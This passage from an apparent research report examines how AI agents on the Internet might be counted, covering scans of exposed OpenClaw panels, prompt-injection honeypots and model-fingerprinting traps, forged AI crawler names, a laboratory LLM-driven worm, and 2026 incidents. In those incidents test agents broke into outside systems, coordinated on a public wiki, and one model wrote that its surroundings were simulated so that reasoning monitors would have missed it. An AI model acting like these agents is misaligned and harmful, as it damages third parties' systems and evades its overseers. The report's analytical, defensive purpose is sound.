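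Other counts from those weeks are roughly in line with Bitsight's. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) gives 21,639 for 31 January, and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io, gives more than 17,500 on 3 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, had found panels at 28,663 addresses. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports that SecurityScorecard's total soon passed 135,000. Some of this increase may be real, but most of it seems more likely to come from a change in what the company was counting. Its published percentages also need care, because the 12,812 instances it flagged as open to remote takeover are 45% of 28,663, while the same summary calls 63% of deployments exploitable.

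The half million came from a live demonstration. Claw Times (2026) reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys during an interview with VentureBeat at RSAC 2026, a security conference. Maor recalled 6,300 instances in the first week and 230,000 a week before the interview, and now saw "almost half a million". This figure is hard to reconcile with the others from Censys data:

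| Date | OpenClaw figure from Censys data | What the search counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| March 2026 | Almost 500,000 | Results of Maor's live search |
| 31 March 2026 | 63,070 | Services labelled OpenClaw on four ports, scanned within the previous day or so |
| 7 April 2026 | 85,478 | Exposed control panels |
| Annual report, October 2026 | More than 54,000 | Exposed control panels, probably as of July |

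The March count of half a million and the April count of 85,478 can both be accurate only if more than 80% of the panels disappeared within weeks. Maor may have used a broad search that matched any record containing the program's name, including pages that only mention it. The same panel can also produce several results if it answers on more than one port or website name. Unless someone can reproduce Maor's search, the smaller figures are more credible, because they are fairly consistent with one another and two of them come with a published query.

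News summaries combined the numbers, which made them harder to interpret. AllMind's *OpenClaw has 500,000 instances and no enterprise kill switch* describes almost 500,000 instances, "with 30,000+ showing security risks". If the second number is Bitsight's, it counted every instance Bitsight could find, whether or not it was risky. Neither number was measured in a way that supports dividing one by the other to conclude that about 6% of installations were risky.

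Even the published queries cover different things. The figure of 63,070 comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which compared it with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. However, CyberDesserts searched only port 18789 and three neighbouring ports. Cruz describes a common arrangement that such a search would miss, in which a small web server in front of OpenClaw passes on visitors' requests, so the panel usually appears on an ordinary web port. Censys's own count was 36% higher a week later, so much of the apparent fall may be due to the choice of ports and the switch from one company's data to another's. Comparing Censys's April figure with its later 54,000 is safer and suggests that exposure fell by about 37%, provided that Censys kept the same definition.

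### From servers to agents

None of these numbers is a count of agents. Converting one into the other takes two further quantities. Let S be the number of exposed panels, a the average number of agents running behind each, and e the share of all running OpenClaw agents that have an exposed panel. Then

running agents = S × a / e

Suppose S is 54,000. If half the panels have one agent each and the rest have none (a = 0.5), and 90% of all agents have an exposed panel (e = 0.9), there are 54,000 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 30,000 agents. If the average panel has two agents (a = 2) and only 5% of agents have an exposed panel (e = 0.05), there are 54,000 × 2 / 0.05 = 2.16 million agents. These values of a and e are invented, but the scan results are equally compatible with both totals.

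The value of a is uncertain because the panel is only the program's front page. It can be online before the owner has connected a language model or after the owner has stopped paying for one. The panel may also be a decoy, and one installation can run several agents, each with its own task. A lawful scanner can't log in to check. Censys found that most of the panels required a token, a kind of password, although Cruz notes that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as one.

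The value of e depends largely on how people install the program. Cruz explains that users choose during setup whether OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same machine, from any network, or through a private network. Censys says the first option is the default, but SiliconANGLE, reporting on SecurityScorecard's research, says the program accepts connections from all networks "out of the box". If Censys is right, exposed panels belong to the minority of users who changed the setting or put something in front of the program, and e could be very small.

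An agent can carry out its owner's instructions without accepting connections from outside. It opens one connection to the messaging service to receive those instructions and another to the company that runs the language model. Nothing on the machine answers a probe, so a scan misses the agent, as it misses most devices behind home routers.

Owners can reach the control panel from elsewhere without exposing it to scans. With a Cloudflare Tunnel, the machine opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, and visitors go through Cloudflare's servers. Censys reports that many operators were said to be doing this in January, but nobody had published a figure. Scans will miss a larger share of agents in a country where users prefer tunnels than in one where they open ports. Censys suspected that this kind of bias had affected its map of OpenClaw, in which at least 30% of the instances were on Alibaba's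 cloud.

Closing a port therefore lowers the count without stopping any agents. CyberDesserts notes, about the decline it reported, that an owner who hides the panel is still running the same program with the same permissions, often beside a database or a remote-login service. Fewer exposed panels give attackers fewer chances to break in through them, but the number of agents could still be growing.

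Attackers have reason to avoid exposure, but those who run agents sometimes expose them by accident. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study how an autonomous attacking agent worked because the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which made its files visible to outsiders. Without that server, a scanner could not have found the files. Scans are therefore likely to find careless operators more often than careful ones, and the total number of operators can't be inferred from the careless ones found.

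A scan also doesn't show who is directing an agent. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half of the OpenClaw instances in the CyberDesserts count, but those companies own the addresses and rent the machines to customers. Bitsight tried to match the instances it found to organisations, and the largest group was in the technology sector, which includes cloud and hosting companies. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which may be a reason to investigate them but doesn't prove that intruders control the agents now.

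Whether anyone has authorised the agent usually depends on facts that aren't on the network. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to CyberDesserts. A ban like this could make a permitted installation forbidden without changing the page it sends to a scanner. Similarly, a tester whose client has agreed to a practice attack and a criminal can run the same version of ARTEX on the same kind of rented server.

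The owner and the user of a model server may be different people. SecurityWeek mentions an operation in which an attacker hijacked more than 30 language models and sold access to them. The owners had set up their servers legitimately, and a scan would have correctly labelled the machines as model servers. Any agents that the attacker's customers connected to these servers would have been running somewhere else.

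## Recognising AI agents by the traffic they send

An AI agent that accepts no incoming connections still has to make outgoing ones, and the operators of the websites it reads or the machines it attacks can record that traffic. Using these records to count agents requires a feature of the traffic that distinguishes agents from ordinary scripts and people.

### Opening packets at a telescope

A telescope never replies, so any sign of an agent would have to be in the opening packets, their timing or their targets. There is little reason to expect one, because an agent scanning a network will usually run an existing program such as ZMap rather than write the packets itself, and ZMap sends the same packets whether a person or an agent starts it. The agent's machine will reach a telescope as soon as any other machine that probes at the same speed, and its traffic will look the same as theirs.

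In *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI in 192 million packets from Merit's telescope. They took 2 million packets at each of four times of day on the 15th of every month in 2021 and 2025. They called the 2021 packets the "baseline" and the 2025 packets "bot traffic", and attributed the differences to AI-assisted bots. They labelled the packets only by year and had no separate evidence that AI was behind any of them. Bots must have sent much of the 2021 traffic too, because Mirai had been scanning the Internet since 2016. Many things also changed in those four years besides AI, including which companies run scans and where they rent servers.

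The timing evidence is a spike in gaps of 1 to 100 milliseconds between consecutive packets, which the team interprets as bots pausing deliberately to avoid notice. But the 2025 packets came from more than half a million addresses and arrived at about 43,900 a second, an average gap of 0.02 milliseconds. Consecutive packets will usually have different senders, so a longer gap between them doesn't show that either sender paused. Measuring the gaps for each sender separately wouldn't solve the problem, because a scanner that never pauses can also produce gaps in this range. ZMap at full speed sends 1.44 million packets a second to about 3.7 billion addresses, so a packet reaches one of Merit's 476,000 addresses roughly every 5 milliseconds.

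The port evidence is a rise from 0.82% to 1.51% in the share of packets sent to 17 ports used by industrial equipment. About 339,000 of the roughly 663,000 extra packets went to port 2222, which some industrial devices use but which is also a popular alternative port for SSH. Without the extra packets to port 2222, the share would have risen only to 1.15%. Even a real surge of interest in industrial equipment wouldn't show whether people, scripts or agents were choosing the targets.

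Carbajal and colleagues also report that 97.47% of the 2025 bot traffic evaded a simulated alarm. They had set the alarm at 57,102 packets a second, a level that the telescope's total traffic rarely reached in 2021. Average traffic was only 16% higher in 2025, so the total seldom reached that level then either. Because the alarm was based on total traffic, the result can't show that any particular bot was hiding. The team plans to add honeypots to see what the senders do after connecting.

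Agents may also not need to scan. GreyNoise describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents combined OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. The attacker had built the target lists from Netlas, one of the commercial search engines compared earlier, so the agents could go straight to known machines. The lists would not have included any of a telescope's addresses.

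### Instructions hidden in a decoy

A honeypot replies to its visitors, and what a visitor does next may reveal that it is a language model. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) was among the first studies to use this. It modified a standard SSH honeypot by adding text addressed to a language model, known as prompt injection, to the welcome message, some files and the output of some commands. One command's output, for example, mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first American president. An agent that reads this output might work out that it should type "Washington", but a script that runs a fixed list of commands won't. The honeypot then asked any visitor that had typed it for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which might reveal the agent's instructions.

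A person could also follow the hidden text, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. Agents they built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. But most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot were just as fast. Speed can therefore help rule out people among the visitors that followed the hidden text, but it can't distinguish an agent from a script.

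In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts at ten addresses, including eight from potential agents, which were visitors that followed its hidden text. One of the eight also passed the timing test, with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person, so following the text does not confirm that a visitor is an agent.

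Dropzone AI, a security company, gives a later tally of more than 12.4 million interactions with the honeypot, nine of which stood out as possible AI. At the original rate, the additional 4.3 million interactions should have produced about four more detections, but they produced one. The shortfall could easily be chance. Palisade Research, which runs the honeypot, has since put the total at 16.6 million interactions.

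One script can make thousands of attempts while an agent may need only one session, so these numbers don't show that about one attack in a million came from an agent, though they are often read that way. The test's sensitivity in the wild is also unknown, because an agent that ignored the hidden text left the same record as a script.

Sensitivity probably also changes as models do. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a similar hidden instruction on five current models, asking each to report its name to a particular web address. In 30 runs, the agents sent 27 reports to the address, but each was either empty or gave a name other than the agent's own. A hidden instruction may therefore still show that an agent is present when it no longer shows which one.

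### Identifying the model and the harness

Pasquini and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different approach, in which the decoy requests revealing information as a normal step towards something the agent is trying to get. They call such decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" showed where they came from.

One trap is an MCP server that appears to hold access keys for electricity substations. It works in three stages:

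1. To open a session, the visitor has to state which model it uses. The real protocol doesn't require this. The trap refuses badly formed names, placeholders and the names of old models that agents often borrow, and then asks again.
2. The visitor requests the keys, and the trap asks for some paperwork first, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change.
3. Once the visitor has written the last piece, the trap releases the (fake) keys.

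The researchers take the first acceptable name as the answer. If there isn't one, they compare the visitor's writing with samples from known models. Their software breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and picks the model whose average profile is closest to the visitor's.

Agents did not reliably give their own names. They gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is no longer available. One run with Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts to open a session under 69 different names. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Refusing the names that agents commonly gave falsely raised accuracy, with the first acceptable name correct in 89% of runs.

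The table shows how often the researchers identified the right model. In the first three rows they chose among all 15 models, so random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

| Decoy | Stated name | Writing alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk for approving changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | – | – |
| Desk for approving changes, six models told to give a false name | 8% | 77% | 8% |

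The combined method averaged 90% accuracy over the 15 models, ranging from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok 4.6. It did about as well when the researchers left one harness or one type of task out of the samples and then tested on it. Most of this accuracy comes from agents stating their names, as the last row shows. When the operator told the agents to lie, 92% of runs gave the false name, and the combined method labelled those runs with it. The agents' writing still identified the right model in 77% of runs.

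The researchers suggest trusting a stated name only if they already have writing samples from that model, which raises the 8% to 79%. With this rule, however, they can no longer use the trap to discover new models from the names those models state.

Recognising the harness takes different tests, because it has little influence on what the model writes but controls how commands run and what the model sees of the results. Some harnesses, for example, hide the middle of certain kinds of password or access token in a command's output before passing it to the model. The kinds differ between harnesses, so the decoy leaks three kinds. If the visitor later tries to log in with a shortened version of one, it is probably using a harness that hides that kind. The decoy can also leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and record when the visitor gives up, or check whether several requests arrive together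 or one at a time.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules for these tests in advance and tried them on four harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs, but in more than half of these successes the evidence was only suggestive, because the model could have produced the same behaviour itself. The published percentages also imply that there were only about 70 runs. Claude Code ran with only one model, Claude Opus 5, so those runs can't distinguish the harness's behaviour from the model's.

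Other researchers have had similar success with smaller sets. Pasquini and colleagues cite a system called Trace that used the commands agents typed on a honeypot to identify the correct model family in 98% of sessions. The test covered seven models, each from a different family, and a single attack scenario.

It is unclear how much of this accuracy would carry over to the open Internet. The writing test always picks the closest known model, so it will mislabel any unfamiliar one. The researchers had also refined their traps through repeated trials on five of the 15 models, which may have made the traps work better on the tested models than on others. And every agent in the experiment was instructed to attack the decoy, whereas a real one may never find it or may decide it is not worth attacking.

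The experiment's most important limitation for counting agents is that every visitor was an agent. The 90% is the chance of naming the right model when the visitor is an agent, and the experiment didn't measure a false-positive rate for scripts or people. That rate may well be low, because a simple scanning script won't write a risk assessment, but a person could ask a chatbot to write one and paste it in.

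A small trial on the Internet has recorded real attack attempts. One trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the laboratory tests. The trial has produced few such cases so far, and there is usually no way to check them. An attacker's mistake could make a check possible, like the one that exposed the files Unit 42 studied, which named both the model and the harness.

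### Forged crawler names

Programs that visit websites normally identify themselves in a line of each request called the user agent. AI companies publish the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for them. Counting requests that carry those names may be an easy way to estimate some AI traffic, but it misses AI programs that don't identify themselves.

A user agent that names an AI crawler doesn't reliably identify the sender. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* (2026) reports that scanners used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while searching for files that contain passwords and access keys. Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal numbers. According to Markovic (2026), in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, these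 requests shared one technical fingerprint, which had appeared with more than 1,500 different user agents in 90 days, most of them the names of ordinary browsers.

GreyNoise could identify the scanners posing as AI crawlers because AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 scanner addresses was on those lists. The scanners also never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other and never requested password files.

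Posing as an AI crawler is widespread. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests that did so while looking for private files. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller campaign, in which six rented Google Cloud machines attacked a group of honeypots over six days. Each run went through between 43 and 473 forged user agents. The honeypots offered fake Amazon cloud credentials that raise an alarm when used. In one case, the attacker was trying stolen credentials on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of taking them. hrbrmstr attributes the whole campaign to a single script, though that speed might suggest an AI agent.

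Real agents may not identify themselves as AI. In one Shibboleth run, the Kimi K3 model, working in OpenClaw, sent every request with the user agent of curl, a common program for fetching web pages. Counting by user agent would therefore include scripts that pretend to be AI and miss agents that use ordinary tools. Address lists solve this problem only for crawlers that a company openly runs, and nobody publishes the addresses of an agent that has escaped its operator's control.

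### Decoy AI servers

Attackers also look for the exposed model servers described in the previous section. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, for 84 days up to 20 September 2026. The decoys had no language model and gave prepared or simple calculated answers. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

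About 79% of these interactions were only requests for the software's version or for information about its models. Most of the others were prompts for the supposed model, but more than half of these were simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. The senders were probably checking that the server worked or trying to find out which model it ran. SecurityWeek reports a similar campaign from two addresses. GreyNoise thought the attacker in that campaign was using harmless questions to identify models before a larger operation.

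The prompts are in ordinary language because their senders expected a language model to read them. The senders needn't be language models themselves, since a script can send thousands of arithmetic questions. Elzer and colleagues were studying attacks on AI servers and didn't try to determine which attackers were AI.

Some visitors told the decoy that it could use tools, such as reading a file, writing a file or checking the weather, and the researchers take this as an attempt to use the model as an agent. An agent that used somebody else's model server would have to send it the harness's instructions, its list of tools and the results of earlier steps, so a decoy could record much more about the agent than an SSH honeypot can. However, the tools in these requests look more like standard test examples than those of a working agent, and a decoy's prepared answers wouldn't keep a real agent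 going for long.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) tried a more direct test in *InferD*. Their decoy imitated 14 kinds of AI service, including OpenClaw, and they planted fake access keys for attackers to steal. Anyone who used these keys would receive a unique marker in some of the replies. If the marker later appeared in another request, a language model had probably read the reply and repeated part of it.

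In eight weeks, the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and no markers came back. However, no visitor used the planted keys, which were needed to trigger the replies that could carry a marker, so the result does not show how many visitors were agents. The test also relies on follow-up requests, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe their evidence on agents as limited and make no claims about the wider population.

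### What a honeypot count estimates

The expected number of detections can be written as

detections = A × v × s

where A is the number of agents at work, v is the average number of visits each makes to the decoys during the study, and s is the chance that the test recognises an agent on a visit. For a worm that picks its targets at random, researchers can calculate the equivalent of v from the size of the telescope. For agents, they would need to know how the agents choose their targets.

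Suppose 1,000 agents attack SSH servers that they pick at random from a list of 5 million, and ten servers on the list are decoys. The decoys will receive an average of one visit in total if each agent attacks 500 servers, but 100 visits from the same number of agents if each attacks 50,000. A test that misses half of the visits would halve both figures.

Honeypots miss agents that attack something else. The hundreds of agents in the PaperCut campaign had no reason to try an SSH honeypot, and an agent that attacks nobody would have no reason to visit any honeypot. In *SoK*, a review of research on honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) found that honeypots on the public Internet mostly attract unsophisticated automated attacks. Agents can also sometimes recognise honeypots.

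A honeypot count is therefore an estimate of visits by agents that attack decoys of that kind. It is difficult to work out the number of agents from the number of visits, because one agent may return from several addresses and many agents may share an address. The names that visitors give don't identify agents as a permanent identifier like Torpig's would, since a single agent produced all 69 names in the Grok run. Two agents that use the same model and harness could also look identical.

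Such counts can still help track a trend if the decoys stay the same and researchers regularly test them on new models. Without those tests, a fall in detections could mean either that fewer agents are attacking or that newer ones no longer respond to the bait. Identifying the model and harness also doesn't reveal who is directing the agent, or whether anyone is, since anybody can install OpenCode and connect it to a DeepSeek model.

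## Whether rogue AI agents on rented or compromised machines could be counted

A rogue AI agent is one that keeps running outside the control of anyone responsible for it. Whether outsiders could count such agents depends mostly on where they run and which machines they contact. The chances of counting them differ greatly among agents that spread like worms, those that stay on a single compromised machine, those that run their own model on a rented server, and those that call a commercial model over the network.

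### A worm driven by a language model

A worm-like AI agent exists, but only in a laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out how to break into each machine it encounters instead of carrying a fixed set of exploits.

The worm runs on a language model that anyone can download and that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. A harness takes the agent through eight phases. In the first five, the agent scans the local network for machines, examines one, breaks in, looks for a way to gain administrator rights and tries it. The last three install a new copy of the agent. If the new host has a suitable GPU, the worm sets up the model there too. Otherwise, the new copy sends its queries to a GPU host that the worm already controls. The copies share stolen passwords, and they reserve targets so that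 two of them don't attack the same machine.

The test network imitated a company with 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and Internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness and could reach all the others, and none ran security software. The researchers released one agent and left it alone for seven days, and they did this 15 times. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and installed running copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but that is their share of the 31.3. Their share of all 33 is 70%.)

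The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network, whereas Code-Red infections doubled in about 37 minutes. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the hundreds of model queries that each target requires. Only 306 of the worm's 954 attacks produced a running copy. Real outbreaks might be slower still, because the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs instead of stolen ones. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a GPU host in 22 of 32 attempts.

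The logistic model would probably describe such a worm badly. It assumes a fixed number of vulnerable machines, but this worm could also use public advisories to exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with such flaws. Each new advisory could therefore enlarge the vulnerable population, as the router exploit did for Mirai. The worm's growth depends on how much computing power it has captured as well as on how many machines it can find.

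Counting the copies took some care even in the laboratory. The agents sometimes rewrote their own code, so the researchers didn't trust the agents' logs and checked every host directly. They could do this because they owned all 33 machines.

### Whether the worm's probes would reach a telescope

In the experiment, the worm looked for targets only on the local network. Company networks mostly use private addresses, and packets to those addresses don't travel across the Internet. If the worm infected every machine in a real company this way, UCSD's telescope would receive no packets from it. CodeRedII, by contrast, sent an eighth of its probes to random addresses, even though it strongly preferred nearby targets.

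The company itself would be in a much better position. Its unused internal addresses could serve as a small telescope, and its security team could look for the traces that Guan and colleagues list, including connections to unusual ports, SSH keys added automatically, and the same passwords tried on one machine after another. The keys might also be detectable from outside, since a scanner can test whether a server accepts a known attacker's key. That would work only if the server's SSH service were open to the Internet and somebody had already obtained the key. Guan and colleagues also warn that these traces come from a prototype with no concealment features, so other AI worms may not leave them.

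To spread to a second company, the worm would have to find targets elsewhere, which the experiment didn't test. Suppose it searched at random, and one public address in 10,000 had a machine it could break into. Finding each victim would take 10,000 probes on average, about 25 of which would reach UCSD's telescope. By the time the worm had found 1,000 victims, the telescope would have received roughly 25,000 of its packets. That is plenty for detecting the hosts, but those packets would be mixed in with the roughly 3.5 billion that UCSD receives every hour. Without a fingerprint, researchers would notice the worm only if it visibly increased the number of sources probing a normally quiet port, as Sality did.

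The worm might instead spread between companies through stored passwords and existing connections, or work from a list of known servers like the one used in the PaperCut attacks. It would then send nothing to unused addresses, so a telescope could miss the whole outbreak, and its operators could not tell from their own data.

### Agents that don't spread

An agent that stays on one compromised machine has less reason to contact strangers at all. Suppose it nevertheless probes 100 random addresses a day. UCSD monitors one address in 394, so the detection formula gives

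packets a day = 100 / 394 ≈ 0.25

chance of at least one packet in a day = 1 − (1 − 1/394)^100 ≈ 22%

Over 30 days the agent would send UCSD an average of 7.6 packets, so it would almost certainly appear at least once. But that is far below any threshold for calling a source a scanner, and the machine's address may change several times in that period. Merit would receive a packet about every 90 days and SURF about every 21 months. A thousand such agents would send UCSD about 250 packets a day, among some 84 billion from other sources.

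An agent that contacts only known services, such as a messaging app and a code repository, sends no traffic to a network telescope. Using a larger telescope or observing for longer will not detect it.

The best evidence of a rogue agent is usually on the machine itself. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes an investigation that recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. A human attacker was directing those agents, so they weren't rogue, but a rogue agent could leave similar records. Investigators would need a reason to examine that server before they could find them.

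A rented server that runs its own model isn't an infected host in the usual sense. Whoever opened the account chose the software, so malware fingerprints won't identify it. A scan can find the model if its server accepts outside connections, as many Ollama servers do, but a model server used only by an agent on the same machine doesn't need to accept them. If a scan finds one, it will look much like any other customer's model server.

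An agent that calls a commercial model can run on almost any computer, since the heavy computation happens elsewhere. Scans for model servers will miss it. But it has to send a request to the model company at every step, so at least one outside organisation has detailed records of what it does.

| Type of agent | Scan | Telescope | Best records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads by exploiting machines | Finds exposed hosts with a known trace | Receives packets if targets are random, none if they are local or from a list | Networks under attack |
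| Stays on a compromised machine | Finds it only if it exposes a service | Receives packets only if it also probes widely | The machine itself |
| Runs its own model on a rented server | Finds it only if it exposes a service | Receives packets only if it also probes widely | Cloud company |
| Calls a commercial model | Finds it only if it exposes a service | Receives packets only if it also probes widely | Model company |

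### What an empty scan would rule out

Researchers might scan for rogue agents and find none. How much this would rule out depends on the share of addresses they scanned, f, and on the sensitivity of their test, s. If N agents' hosts exist, the chance that the scan misses all of them is

(1 − f × s)^N ≈ e^(−N × f × s)

This falls to 5% when N × f × s is about 3. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that there are no more than about

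3 / (f × s)

hosts. If they scan a random 1% of addresses with a test that recognises 10% of agents' hosts, the limit is 3 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 3,000. The table shows how it changes.

| Share of addresses scanned | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 1% | Sensitivity 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

The researchers choose f, but s is hard to estimate. It has to account for every reason a scan might miss a host, including that the host accepts no connections. If one agent in 20 has an exposed service and the test recognises half of those services, s is 2.5%. Researchers could measure the share of services the test recognises by setting up their own agents and scanning them. Nobody knows what share of rogue agents have an exposed service, and that share is very uncertain even for OpenClaw, whose users mostly have nothing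 to hide. If s could be zero, a scan that finds no agents puts no upper limit on how many exist.

The formula also assumes that the scan finds or misses each host independently, but agents that run the same software are more likely to be found or missed together. If the 10% is really a one in ten chance that the fingerprint works on this population at all, the scan will find nothing at least nine times in ten, whether there are 3,000 hosts or 3 million. The calculation then gives no 95% limit. Researchers can therefore accept a low sensitivity only when they know that it comes from differences between hosts.

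### Companies with better records

Cloud companies know which accounts rent GPU servers, how much traffic those servers send and who pays for them, so they could count the servers almost exactly. Identifying which servers run agents would be much harder, and establishing that nobody is supervising an agent would be harder still. Cloud companies have no records of agents on household or office machines.

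A model company receives the text that an agent sends to its model, including the results of earlier steps, which is far better evidence than a packet header. But its records cover only agents that use its own models. Guan and colleagues ran their worm entirely on a downloaded model to show that it could operate without a model company. The records are also most naturally counted by account or session, but one account may run hundreds of agents, and an agent that uses models from two companies appears in both companies' records.

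Network operators can see which addresses exchange data with an AI model provider and how much they exchange. But encryption usually hides the content, and many ordinary customers use the same services. Address sharing also affects an operator's counts unless the operator runs the NAT equipment.

Payment firms would have records only of agents that try to buy something. In one example from 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, and Anthropic learned of them from the model's transcript, not from a payment firm.

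That test was one of several in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's search for such cases is good evidence of how well a model company can count its own stray agents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. The review had overlooked a set of runs that also had Internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them.

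Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, largely from its own research, testing and training. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of Internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but with so few incidents, a search with a sensitivity of only 47% would still find all four about one time in 20.

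Model companies also have trouble recognising misbehaviour in the text. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this. Like scanners, model companies therefore have incomplete coverage and imperfect sensitivity, although they start with much better data.

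### How investigators found the stray agents of 2026

AI companies were running the agents in the 2026 incidents for training or testing and could shut them down, so the agents were not fully rogue. But some acted on other people's systems without permission for days or weeks, and how they were discovered is therefore the best available evidence of which records matter.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion from its own security data and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events. The company concluded that autonomous agents were responsible but couldn't tell which model they used.

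OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep by agents looking for open services inside the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and decided it didn't need to stop. On 19 July another alert, about unusual requests to an identity service, led to a fuller investigation. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have established the connection as firmly from its own records alone.

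The two companies also had different records. Hugging Face could list the attackers' actions but gave no number of agents. OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning and the notes they had left one another on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days inside OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI does report the number of compromised machines, which was 41. Its agents had installed a script that made these machines upload separate result files, so the uploads worked rather like a sinkhole's log.

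Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. In the Mythos 5 case, the model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems detected the malware and removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it. The detection didn't identify the publisher as an AI agent.

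In another of these incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. If they had been random public addresses, the UCSD telescope would have received about 23 packets, just below the threshold of 25 addresses in 15 minutes that Kempen and colleagues used for it. But the model was searching for a system to attack, so it may have contacted only addresses in use, in which case the telescope would have received no packets.

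Government bodies were involved in two more cases. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CPO Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent breached Australia's national health portal in June and that the company didn't tell the government until September. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, according to *An OpenAI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

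Reuters reports that outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found one large group on their own in late August while searching the Internet for unauthorised agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) says they asked a language model which kinds of website accept edits through ordinary page requests, and it suggested old wikis, among others. This led them to a dormant German wiki for programmers, where agents had made about 13,000 edits in one week of June to share answers to a timed task. A moderator had noticed the edits at the start of that month and removed them as spam. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the researchers published.

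It is still unclear how many agents used the wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. One agent can use many names, as the Grok run with 69 names showed, and two agents may choose the same one. IP addresses don't settle the question either. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

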